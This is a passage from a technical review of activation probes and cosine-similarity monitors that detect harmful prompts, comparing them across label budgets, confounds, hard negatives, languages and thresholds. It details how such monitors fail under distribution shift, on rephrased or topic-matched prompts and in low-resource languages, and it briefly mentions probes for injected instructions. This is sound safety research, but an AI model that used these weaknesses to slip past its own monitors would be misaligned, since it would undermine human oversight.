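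Asking the model directly was a strong baseline, and probes beat it only when they had enough training data. Probes did substantially better at detecting false answers, where the full training set had about 8,000 examples. The model's own answer was harder to beat for harassment and violence, which each have a few hundred positive training examples.

The most label-efficient method adds a question after the passage and trains a probe on the activation at the last token of the question. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant evidence at that token. The model must process the text again, so this method loses much of the compute that a probe usually saves.

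Labels were less useful when used in other ways. Putting 1 to 32 labelled examples in the prompt did not help, and tended to make the answers worse for harassment and violence. A principal-component direction like the one Zou and colleagues used, computed from activations after the question, did no better than the model's answer.

These results probably understate what prompting can do, because Tillman and Mossing spent little effort on wording the prompts and did not let the model reason before answering. They also did not systematically test fine-tuning, though they mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods.

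### Labels for choosing a layer and pooling

Builders choose a layer by comparing AUROCs that are often close together. If a layer's true AUROC is 0.9, the standard error of the measured value, by a standard approximation, is about 0.07 with 10 validation examples per class, 0.03 with 50 and 0.007 with 1,000. The differences between layers are somewhat more reliable than this if the builder tests every layer on the same examples.

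Fifty examples per class are enough to avoid bad layers but not to rank good ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* used 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to choose a layer. Avoiding bad layers mattered in its Qwen2.5 models, where the difference of means had an AUROC below 0.80 across many consecutive layers.

With very few labels, it is impossible to choose between most methods by their validation scores. Kantamneni and colleagues used cross-validation for training sets of up to 128 examples and held out a fifth of the data for larger ones. At the smallest sizes, most methods tied with perfect validation scores. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* fixed the layer and the settings in advance, which left all the positive examples for training.

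A default layer or pooling method taken from other work is only a rough guide. Tillman and Mossing found the best layer about three quarters of the way through GPT-4o, while Kantamneni and colleagues found it about halfway through Llama-3.1-8B. For pooling, Tillman and Mossing found that the last token worked much better than a mean of length-normalised activations, whereas McKenzie and colleagues had better results with a mean.

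### When every harmful prompt is a question

Suppose every harmful prompt in a training set is a question and every harmless one is an instruction. Each activation has two coordinates, one for form and one for harm. The form coordinate averages 3 for questions and −3 for instructions, and the harm coordinate averages 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Among prompts of the same form and class, the form coordinate has a variance of 0.25 and the harm coordinate has a variance of 1.

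The builder tests the monitor on a harmless question at (3, −1), with a cutoff of zero. The table shows the weights each method gives to form and harm, and what it does with this prompt. In the second and third rows, the builder has replaced some examples in each class with ones of the opposite form.

| Examples with the opposite form | Difference of means | LDA | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
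| none | (1, 0.33), flags | (1, 0.08), flags | (1, 0.36), flags |
| a quarter of each class | (1, 0.67), flags | (0.21, 1), passes | (1, 0.20), flags |
| half of each class | (0, 1), passes | (0, 1), passes | (1, 0), flags |

When the training set has no counterexamples, all three methods separate it almost perfectly, but they flag the harmless question and would miss a harmful instruction at (−3, 1). LDA relies on form the most because form is less noisy than harm. A trained classifier can therefore rely on a confound even more than a difference of means does.

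LDA also needs fewer counterexamples to recover than the difference of means does. When a quarter of the examples break the pattern, form (whether a prompt is a question) varies a lot within each class, so LDA gives it much less weight. The difference of means still includes the average difference in form. The principal component gets worse as the set becomes balanced, because form remains the largest source of variation, and at perfect balance it measures only form. An extraction method like CAST's runs this risk if it subtracts one overall mean, but not if it centres each pair separately and both prompts in a pair have the same form.

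Real datasets contain confounds like this. Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does, so final punctuation alone separates them with an AUROC above 0.99. The harmful-intent study removed this punctuation before computing any activations. In one dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues used, ChatGPT's text more often ended in a full stop and human text more often ended in a space. A logistic regression trained on that dataset responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. A text-only baseline can reveal such problems before the builder trains a probe.

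### Matched pairs and hard negatives

Matched pairs remove confounds by giving each harmful prompt a harmless partner with the same topic, form and length. If c represents the content they share and δ represents the difference in harmfulness, their activations are roughly c + δ/2 and c − δ/2, and subtracting the second from the first leaves δ. Subtracting the class means also cancels the shared content, because each c appears once in each class.

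The content that a harmful prompt shares with its harmless partner cancels when the two are compared, but in use the monitor scores each prompt alone, so that content affects the score. Suppose the harmful and harmless prompts about locks score 5 and 4, and those about cooking score 1 and 0. Each harmful prompt scores higher than its partner, but no threshold separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes this pattern in probes tested on matched synthetic requests. Unlike a difference of means, a probe trained on pairs from many topics can learn to give less weight to directions along which topics differ.

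Hard negatives are harmless prompts that match harmful ones more loosely, by resembling them in wording or topic. Tsatsos shows why they are needed, with probes that flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent collection. In training, hard negatives serve as the counterexamples in the table above.

Harmless training examples that resemble attacks work best when the harmful examples vary too. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) trains probes to detect malicious instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads. In standard training data, no harmless example is formatted like an attack, so a probe can predict the label from formatting alone. The study adds harmless requests with the same position and formatting as the attacks, along with attacks in plain text. When the plain-text attacks were left out of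 training, the probe flagged fewer plain-text attacks.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, measured how much the choice of negatives affects a result. They trained logistic regression probes on 200 harmful and 250 harmless English prompts, then tested them on translations into nine languages. The easy set paired AdvBench with Alpaca. The hard set came from XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound harmful and unsafe prompts written to contrast with them. (The paper describes the 200 contrast prompts as safe, apparently by mistake.) The results for Qwen2.5-7B include:

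| Language | AUROC, easy negatives | AUROC, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe appears to work in every language with easy negatives, but it is close to chance in Amharic with hard ones. Poor translation does not fully explain the drop, which was 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese despite similar measured translation quality. The choice of negatives also moved the best layer from 13 to 23 out of 28, so a layer chosen on easy examples may work poorly on hard ones.

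In English, 450 prompts were enough to separate the hard set almost perfectly, which is encouraging, but the training and test prompts came from the same collection. Balani and Panda also cite a 2026 study by Schwarz in which a difference-of-means probe's AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on unrelated sources to between 0.59 and 0.69 on matched pairs.

Whether a prompt is a hard negative depends on the harmful prompts in the same test. In the harmful-intent study, the fitted direction separated AdvBench from the harmless XSTest prompts slightly better than from Alpaca (AUROC 0.998 versus 0.992), probably because AdvBench prompts are direct instructions and differ in form from the XSTest prompts.

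### Few harmful examples, and examples written by a model

Harmless text is usually plentiful and harmful examples may be rare. With n⁺ harmful and n⁻ harmless examples, the expected squared error in the difference of means is

T (1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻)

With five harmful examples, increasing the number of harmless examples from five to 1,750 halves the error, from 0.4T to 0.2T. Reducing it much further requires more harmful examples. A trained probe may gain more from the additional harmless examples, because they also provide information about how much each coordinate varies.

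*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* compared balanced training with training on all available negatives for detecting spam emails (1,750 negatives) and dishonest answers (340 negatives). Training weighted errors on the rare class more heavily to compensate for its size. The table shows how much the additional negatives improved the five best probes on average.

| Task and number of positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in share caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
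|---|---|---|
| Spam, 1 to 10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Dishonesty, 1 to 10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Spam, 50 to 150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Dishonesty, 50 to 150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

The gain in AUROC almost disappears with 50 or more positive examples. When the study applied the spam probes to text messages instead of emails, the additional negatives slightly reduced the share of spam caught at both sizes. Both tasks excluded examples that the model itself got wrong, so subtler misbehaviour could need more labels.

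A language model can write more positive examples. In the spam task, GPT-4o-mini expanded sets of 1 to 10 real emails. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling the number of real emails would have. Expanding the set tenfold or twentyfold made performance worse, especially with very few real emails, and some of the generated emails were very similar to each other.

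Expanding the positive examples with synthetic ones hurt the cosine rule most. After a twentyfold expansion, 95% of the positive examples are synthetic, so the class mean mostly reflects the generator's style. Linear probes benefited moderately, but less at the highest expansion factors.

Synthetic data can sometimes substitute well for real data. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations and report an average AUROC above 0.91 on real conversations outside the training distribution. The spam generator worked from at most ten emails, which limits how varied its output can be.

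### Wrong labels

Suppose a share a of the examples labelled harmful are really harmless, and a share b of those labelled harmless are really harmful. If the errors are random, the expected difference of means is

(1 − a − b)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Random labeling errors shorten the difference between the class means without changing its expected direction, so sampling noise matters more. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, the difference shrinks to 0.8 of its true length, and the builder needs about 1.6 times as many examples for the same precision.

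A labeller's false positives do much more damage when harmful prompts are rare. If a dataset has 1,800 harmless prompts and 6 harmful ones, and the labeller wrongly marks 1% of the harmless prompts as harmful, the harmful class contains 18 wrong examples and 6 right ones. The difference of means shrinks to a quarter of its length. Reviewing those 24 examples by hand would fix the problem quickly.

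Labelling errors are often systematic, however. If a labeller marks text as harmful because it contains violent words, the classes will differ consistently in their use of those words, and more data labelled the same way won't remove the difference. Individual errors also affect fitted classifiers more than they affect class means, because mislabelled examples tend to fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

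A probe can also help find labelling mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues studied CoLA, a public collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. A logistic regression probe trained on the original labels still confidently classified "An example of these substances be tobacco" as ungrammatical, although CoLA labels it as grammatical. A builder can first check the examples on which a probe disagrees most strongly with the labels.

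On the mislabelled sentences, a classifier based on a single autoencoder feature agreed with the corrected labels much more often than logistic regression did. It had so few parameters to fit that it was less able to learn the labelling errors.

### Harmless data alone

A builder with no harmful examples can measure how far a new activation lies from typical harmless ones and flag the most distant. This detects unusual prompts, which need not be harmful. For example, if the first coordinate represents harm and the second represents language, harmless English prompts might lie near (0, 0), a harmful English prompt at (3, 0), and a harmless Swahili prompt at (0, 8). Any distance cutoff that flags the harmful prompt also flags the Swahili one, because the Swahili prompt is farther from the harmless English prompts.

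Measuring distance from the mean also dilutes a signal that lies along one direction. Suppose an activation has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and harm moves it by 5 along one direction. The squared distance of a harmless prompt from the mean averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. Harm adds only 25 to that average, so the AUROC is about 0.58. A builder who knew the direction could project the same activations onto it and get an AUROC above 0.999.

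*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) proposes a monitor that needs no harmful examples. It scores a prompt by the angle between the prompt's activation and the average activation of harmless prompts. The same author later tested this score in the harmful-intent study, along with others computed without harmful examples. In all 12 models, these scores had AUROCs below 0.78 and caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

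Even these AUROCs depend on some harmful labels, because the study reversed any score whose AUROC fell below 0.5. With only harmless data, a builder can't tell whether harmful prompts lie further from the harmless average or closer to it.

The results also depended on the harmless prompts used in the test. In one Qwen3.5 model, the angle separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of only 0.625, but separated AdvBench from the harmless XSTest prompts with an AUROC of 0.970. The average harmless activation came from Alpaca, so the score was probably detecting that XSTest prompts are unlike Alpaca prompts. Such a score may still help a builder decide which prompts to label next, since existing labels are least informative about the most unusual traffic.

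## What happens on prompts unlike the training set

Once in use, a monitor receives prompts that differ from its training data in topic, format, source or language, which researchers call distribution shift. Both cosine rules and trained probes perform worse under this shift, mostly for the same reason. The tests below use prompts that nobody had tuned against the monitor. Deliberate optimisation against a monitor is a separate problem, and it can defeat either kind.

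### Shortcut learning

A classifier learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no necessary connection to it. When the examples of each class come from a different dataset, punctuation, phrasing and topic can all be shortcuts. A direction computed from class means also includes these features, because averaging keeps whatever the examples of a class have in common.

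LDA can rely on a shortcut more heavily than the difference of means does, as in the earlier example of questions and instructions. How much this matters depends on how the shortcut changes in new prompts.

In an invented example, one coordinate reflects harm and another reflects formatting. In training, both average 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The harm coordinate has a variance of 1 within each class, and the formatting coordinate has a variance of 0.25. The difference of means weights them equally, while LDA gives formatting four times the weight of harm. The Gaussian formula for the AUROC then gives:

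| New prompts | Difference of means | LDA |
|---|---|---|
| formatting predicts harm, as in training | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| formatting is the same in both classes | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| formatting predicts the opposite | 0.50 | 0.03 |

LDA is slightly better on familiar prompts and much worse on unfamiliar ones. If instead the noisy coordinate fails to carry over, LDA does better on new prompts too, because it has already given that coordinate little weight. Which method does better on new prompts therefore depends on whether the most consistent differences in the training data still hold in the new data.

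### Cleaned prompts and word counts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for malicious prompts mostly learn shortcuts. They trained SVMs on the last token's activation at the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each SVM was trained on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

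They then tested the probes on prompt collections that were not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the share of each new collection flagged by the probes for three of the models.

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
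| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

These rates depend on the probes' default threshold, but a poorly chosen threshold does not explain the worst results. The second Gemma probe flagged a tenth of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones in HarmBench, which is worse than flagging at random. One plausible cause is that the harmful training examples were questions, whereas AdvBench, like most of Alpaca, consists of instructions.

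In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content of each harmful prompt but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the SVM. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned prompts, the SVMs flagged at most 17% of them, and in one case none.

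Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to how requests are phrased in collections of harmful prompts. The cleaned prompts are good evidence for this, since their phrasing was enough to trigger a flag without any harmful content. The rephrased prompts are weaker evidence because all of them were harmless. A probe that misses most harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections might also miss a rephrased harmful prompt. In that case, the fall in false alarms would only mean that rephrasing had made the text less like the training data.

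The probes also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest. Their training sets had few if any harmless examples that resembled harmful ones, so training did little to discourage them from relying on phrasing or vocabulary. These failures were therefore partly due to the training data, and adding such examples, known as hard negatives, could have corrected that part.

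Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate how likely each class is from how often each word or short phrase occurs in it. These classifiers were between 84% and 100% accurate on prompts from the training collections, and usually above 95%. Since a classifier that uses only words and short phrases can separate these collections, a probe's near-perfect accuracy on them is no evidence that it detects harm. This doesn't show that the probe uses the same words as naive Bayes, because two classifiers can agree on familiar prompts and disagree on new ones.

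The models did much better when asked directly. Three of them correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench without any training examples. The models evidently had the information needed to recognise most of these harmful prompts, though not along the direction the probes found. Wang and colleagues give no such figures for the cleaned prompts or XSTest, where the models might have made some of the same mistakes as the probes.

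### Holding out whole datasets

More varied training data should make any one shortcut less useful. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how much this helps, using 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions planted in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract secrets, and ordinary text.

Standard cross-validation mixes all the datasets and then splits the prompts, so every dataset appears in both training and test data. Fomin instead trained on all the datasets except one, tested on that one, and repeated this for each dataset. Two of them share the same system prompts, so he merged them, which left 17. With logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

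| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Official test sets of the training datasets | 0.997 |
| Datasets left out of training | 0.912 |

An AUROC of 0.912 means that 8.8% of harmful–harmless pairs were in the wrong order, up from 0.4%. Across four models from three families, the AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. On the six datasets with official test sets, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points. An official test set therefore cannot replace a new dataset, because its prompts come from the same source as the training prompts.

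Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so a classifier can get every prompt in them right by recognising the dataset. Recognising datasets is easy. A classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset was correct 89% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% of the time using the features of a sparse autoencoder. But this is not the whole explanation, because Fomin also found a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes.

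Computing an AUROC requires both classes, and some datasets contain only one, so Fomin pooled the scores of prompts from all the held-out datasets. Those scores come from separately trained probes and may be on different scales, which could explain some of the drop in the pooled AUROC.

To find the features responsible, Fomin compared each feature's weight w_j in the full classifier with its weight after dataset i was left out:

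r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 when the classifier is trained on all datasets and 0.1 when a collection of emails is left out. Its r_j is at most 0.125, and most of its weight probably comes from those emails. A negative r_j means that the feature's weight changes sign when a dataset is left out. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important autoencoder features were shortcuts. The measure can miss shortcuts when two datasets share the same quirk, because leaving out either one changes the weight very little. The held-out test has the same problem, so the datasets should come from sources that are as independent as possible.

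Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting examples, balancing the classes and removing the directions that identify a dataset, but none closed the gap. The directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify attacks, so removing one kind can damage the other.

No layer or token position worked best for every held-out dataset. On HarmBench, accuracy was 43% at the last token of the user's message and 65% at the last token of the chat template. On the llmail dataset, accuracy was 71% at the first of these positions and 29% at the second. A builder who picks the position with the best average accuracy may therefore pick one that works poorly on the traffic being monitored.

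A quicker check is to see whether a probe separates two harmless corpora, which it ideally should not. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did this with two linear probes on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model:

| AUROC | Harmful from harmless, same benchmark | One harmless corpus from another |
|---|---|---|
| Early-layer probe | 0.643 | 0.866 |
| Middle-layer probe | 0.933 | 0.792 |

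The early-layer probe separated the two harmless corpora from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and Alotaibi and Ahmed call it substantially a topic detector. The middle-layer probe is a good harm detector by the usual test, but its scores on harmless prompts also depend heavily on which corpus they come from. If one corpus sounds more dangerous than the other, part of this difference reflects how harmful the prompts seem rather than their source. Comparing scores across harmless corpora requires no harmful examples, so a builder can run this check on samples of the operator's own traffic.

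### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Relying on topic as a shortcut is a particular problem for a safety monitor, because security analysts, moderators and researchers have legitimate reasons to discuss dangerous material. *The Entanglement Wall* measures this problem with 450 pairs of synthetic requests. The requests in each pair have the same topic and similar phrasing, but one asks for harmful help, such as deploying malware, and the other asks for help with legitimate work, such as analysing it. The main test set has 70 pairs.

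The study trained its monitors on only 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. The simplest monitor scores a prompt by the dot product of its activations with the difference-of-means direction. That direction comes from the same class means that a cosine rule uses, but the score isn't a cosine similarity. The study also fitted three classifiers to the same activations: logistic regression, an SVM with a curved boundary and a small neural network. Two text-only baselines used counts of words and of short character sequences. The study set each monitor's threshold so that 95% of a separate set of harmful AdvBench prompts scored above it.

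| Results on the 70 pairs | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, five models | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Logistic regression, five models | 0.799–0.893 | – | – |
| All three fitted classifiers, five models | – | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Text-only baselines | 0.535–0.567 | 73–79% | 66–80% |

On AdvBench and XSTest, the difference of means had an AUROC of at least 0.996. On the pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, it caught nearly every harmful one but also flagged most of the legitimate ones. The fitted classifiers made the opposite mistake and missed harmful requests. Part of this difference comes from the threshold, because the same rule for setting it produced a cutoff that was easier to exceed for the difference of means than for the classifiers.

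Fitted weights did slightly better in comparisons that depend less on the original threshold. Logistic regression's AUROC was 0.015 to 0.097 higher than that of the difference of means, depending on the model. When new thresholds were chosen on some of the pairs and tested on the rest, the average of the miss and false-alarm rates was 23% to 33% for the difference of means and 16% to 30% for logistic regression. In this case, fitting did not make the shortcut problem worse, but it was far from solving it.

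On AdvBench and XSTest, the text-only baselines, which use word and character counts, had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, close to those of the activation monitors. On the pairs, the baselines fell almost to chance, while every activation monitor stayed well above it. The activation monitors must therefore have used something that the word and character counts did not capture.

At the same threshold, the difference of means flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs but at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest. The two studies used different classifiers, token positions and thresholds, so a low false-positive rate on XSTest is weak evidence of how a monitor performs in general, and may be weak evidence of how often it flags legitimate work on sensitive topics.

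Better training data helped much more than a different fitting method. For three of the models, the study corrected the difference of means for covariance, as LDA does, using 3,008 labelled requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories. The AUROC on the 70 pairs was then 0.945 to 0.974. With a threshold chosen on other requests from the same collection, this method and a related one caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets of pairs, they flagged at most 14% of the harmless requests but caught as few as 56% of the harmful ones. The training data, pooling and prompt format all changed at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the covariance correction alone.

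Classifiers trained directly on the pairs had AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs, so the activations contain enough information to separate these requests. However, text-only classifiers trained on the pairs reached 0.908 to 0.955, so the wording of the synthetic requests was also a strong clue to their class. The study's author reviewed all the pairs, and no second person labelled them independently.

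### Probes against a text-only baseline

A text-only baseline is most informative when it is trained on the same labels as the probe and tested on the same shift. Tsatsos used this design in a partial reply to Wang and colleagues. His probes are logistic regressions on the activations of four base models, and his strongest baseline is a logistic regression on sequences of three to five characters.

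The training data was XSTest, in which alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping each harmless type with its harmful counterpart, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth. He then trained on all 450 prompts and tested on OR-Bench, where the classifier had to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful.

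| Model | Probe's AUROC on XSTest | Lead over text | Probe's AUROC on OR-Bench | Lead over text | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

On XSTest, the probe beat the text classifier in all eight groups for all four models. Individual words were poor predictors of the label in the training set, and the probes learned to use a better signal. Wang and colleagues' results therefore don't show a limit on what linear probes can learn.

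On OR-Bench, three of the probes' four leads over the text baseline shrank, and for Llama the probe was not clearly better. The probes also flagged prompts more often when they sounded more dangerous. At their default threshold, they flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions and 59% to 81% of toxic prompts. The rates for harmless prompts that sound harmful fell in between. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The OR-Bench labels come from automatic moderation, so some apparent mistakes could be labeling errors.

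The size of the lead also depends on the strength of the baseline, and character sequences capture little of a sentence's meaning. In Mishra and colleagues' comparison, a classifier on sentence embeddings nearly matched the probe, so a similar baseline might have reduced the leads in the table. Comparing a probe with the best text classifier available for the same cost would help show whether the probe justifies access to the model's activations.

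### From English to other languages

Most labelled safety data is in English, so the builder of a multilingual monitor needs a direction learned mostly from English to work in other languages. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested this for Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and wrote versions adapted to local culture.

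At each layer, Oppong and colleagues computed the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts in English, d_en, and the same difference in the other language, d_ℓ. They then measured how much of the English difference the other language keeps:

retained component = (d_en · d_ℓ) / (d_en · d_en)

It is 100% if harm moves prompts as far along the English direction as it does in English, zero if harm makes no difference along that direction, and negative if it moves prompts the wrong way. For the direct translations at layer 16, the results were:

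| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama keeps more than a tenth. The versions adapted to local culture gave similar results, so most of the loss comes from the change of language rather than from unfamiliar cultural references. Oppong and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that the refusal direction is universal across languages in which models have had safety training. They suggest that this no longer holds when a language has very little training data.

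Detection depends on both the retained component and how much scores vary within each class. Suppose the average activations of harmful and harmless English prompts are four standard deviations apart along the English direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. If the spread is the same in the other language, retaining 27% of that separation gives an AUROC of 0.78, and 10% gives 0.61. A negative component puts the AUROC below 0.5.

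A prompt's language can also shift the scores of harmful and harmless prompts alike. In Llama, harmful Swahili prompts scored higher than harmless ones, but their raw dot products with the English direction were still negative. A cutoff chosen on English prompts could miss most harmful Swahili prompts, even where the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones well enough to be useful.

Fitted weights transferred just as unevenly. Oppong and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on English activations and recorded the probability of harm it assigned to harmful prompts in the other languages. The probabilities were often low for Hausa and Twi. They were higher for Amharic in some settings, especially in Mistral and Qwen2.5, even though the difference of means hardly transferred to Amharic. A high probability is useful only if harmless Amharic prompts get a lower one, and Balani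 and Panda's English-trained probe was close to chance in Amharic when tested with hard negatives. A test in a new language therefore needs hard negatives in that language as well as translated harmful prompts.

### Similarities to anchor examples

A builder can also combine the two kinds of monitor. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* replaces each activation with a list of its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and trains a linear probe on that list. With anchor activations a_1 to a_k, the inputs for a new activation x are

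r_i = arccos(cos(x, a_i)), for i = 1 to k

Suppose the anchors are a request to break into a house, a question to a locksmith and a recipe. If a new prompt's activation is at angles of 40°, 55° and 80° to theirs, the probe's inputs are 0.70, 0.96 and 1.40 radians. Latent Guard similarly compares an activation with two references, the class means, but gives their cosines fixed weights of 1 and −1. The anchored probe uses hundreds of references and learns a weight for each from labelled data.

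The main version joins the activations of all layers into one long vector before measuring angles, so the builder doesn't need to choose a layer. Layers with larger activations have more influence on the angle. For safety monitoring, the study computed the angles between each token's activations in a model's reply and those of 600 anchor prompts, then averaged them over the reply. Llama Guard 3 labeled each exchange as safe or unsafe.

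Replacing thousands of coordinates with 600 angles lowered the AUROC only slightly on familiar data. On BeaverTails, a public collection of safety data, anchored probes had an AUROC of 0.949 and standard probes 0.965. On Toxic-chat, a collection of real conversations, anchored probes had 0.875 and standard probes 0.886.

The study then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on a related one, with the model unchanged. The results depended on the task:

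| Training and test data | Standard probe | Anchored probe |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, average of both directions | 0.783 | 0.779 |
| Correctness of answers, from MATH to the easier GSM8K | 0.630 | 0.753 |

Anchored probes also did better than standard probes in every test of whether the model's activations reveal the right answer to a trivia question, by up to 0.131. They brought no gain on safety. The gains elsewhere may not come from the angles themselves, because the standard probe read a single layer, about 80% of the way through the model, while the anchored probe used all of them. The anchored probe also took only 300 inputs in the trivia and mathematics tests, which makes it less able to fit quirks of the training set.

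Anchored probes have a clearer benefit when moved to another model. The coordinates of two models' activations don't correspond, even when the activations have the same length, and standard probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance. An anchored probe uses angles to the same anchors in every model, so its weights still apply once the new model has processed the anchor prompts. On a new model, the source probe that transferred best among the other models with labels had an average AUROC of 0.864 on BeaverTails and 0.836 on Toxic-chat.

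These averages cover six models from three families. For models outside this group, the AUROC on Toxic-chat ranged from 0.876 for OLMo-3-7B to 0.669 for GPT-OSS-20B. The losses were also larger when measured by the share of unsafe exchanges caught at a 10% false-positive rate.

When both the model and the dataset changed, the AUROC was 0.796 for a probe trained on Toxic-chat and tested on BeaverTails, but 0.651 in the other direction. Toxic-chat conversations lie further from the BeaverTails anchors, so the angles may describe them less well. An operator can measure the distance from new traffic to its nearest anchors without labels, and a large distance is a reason to collect labelled examples of that traffic before relying on the probe.

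## Setting a threshold and keeping it valid

A monitor that ranks prompts well can still work poorly as an alarm, because its performance also depends on the threshold and on how rare harmful prompts are. A threshold that works on one version of a model may also fail on the next.

### Base rates

Suppose a million prompts include 100 harmful ones, and a monitor catches 80 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is genuine. At 0.1%, with the same 80 hits, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and about 1 alarm in 14 is genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.008%. In general, if a share π of the traffic is harmful, t is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate, then

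share of alarms that are genuine = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

An operator who sends flagged prompts to a second, more careful check may accept a false positive rate of 1%, because the second check runs on only about 1% of the traffic. If a flag blocks the reply, a monitor with the same rate wrongly blocks about 10,000 of every million harmless prompts.

### Detection at strict thresholds

The AUROC does not depend on how rare harmful prompts are, and it gives no extra weight to the strict thresholds that rare harm requires. If harmful and harmless scores both follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, the AUROC determines how many harmful prompts the monitor catches at each false-positive rate:

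| AUROC | Caught at 5% | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% | Caught at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% | 33% |

Real scores can deviate from this pattern, especially among the highest-scoring harmless prompts, so the operator has to measure detection at the threshold the monitor will use.

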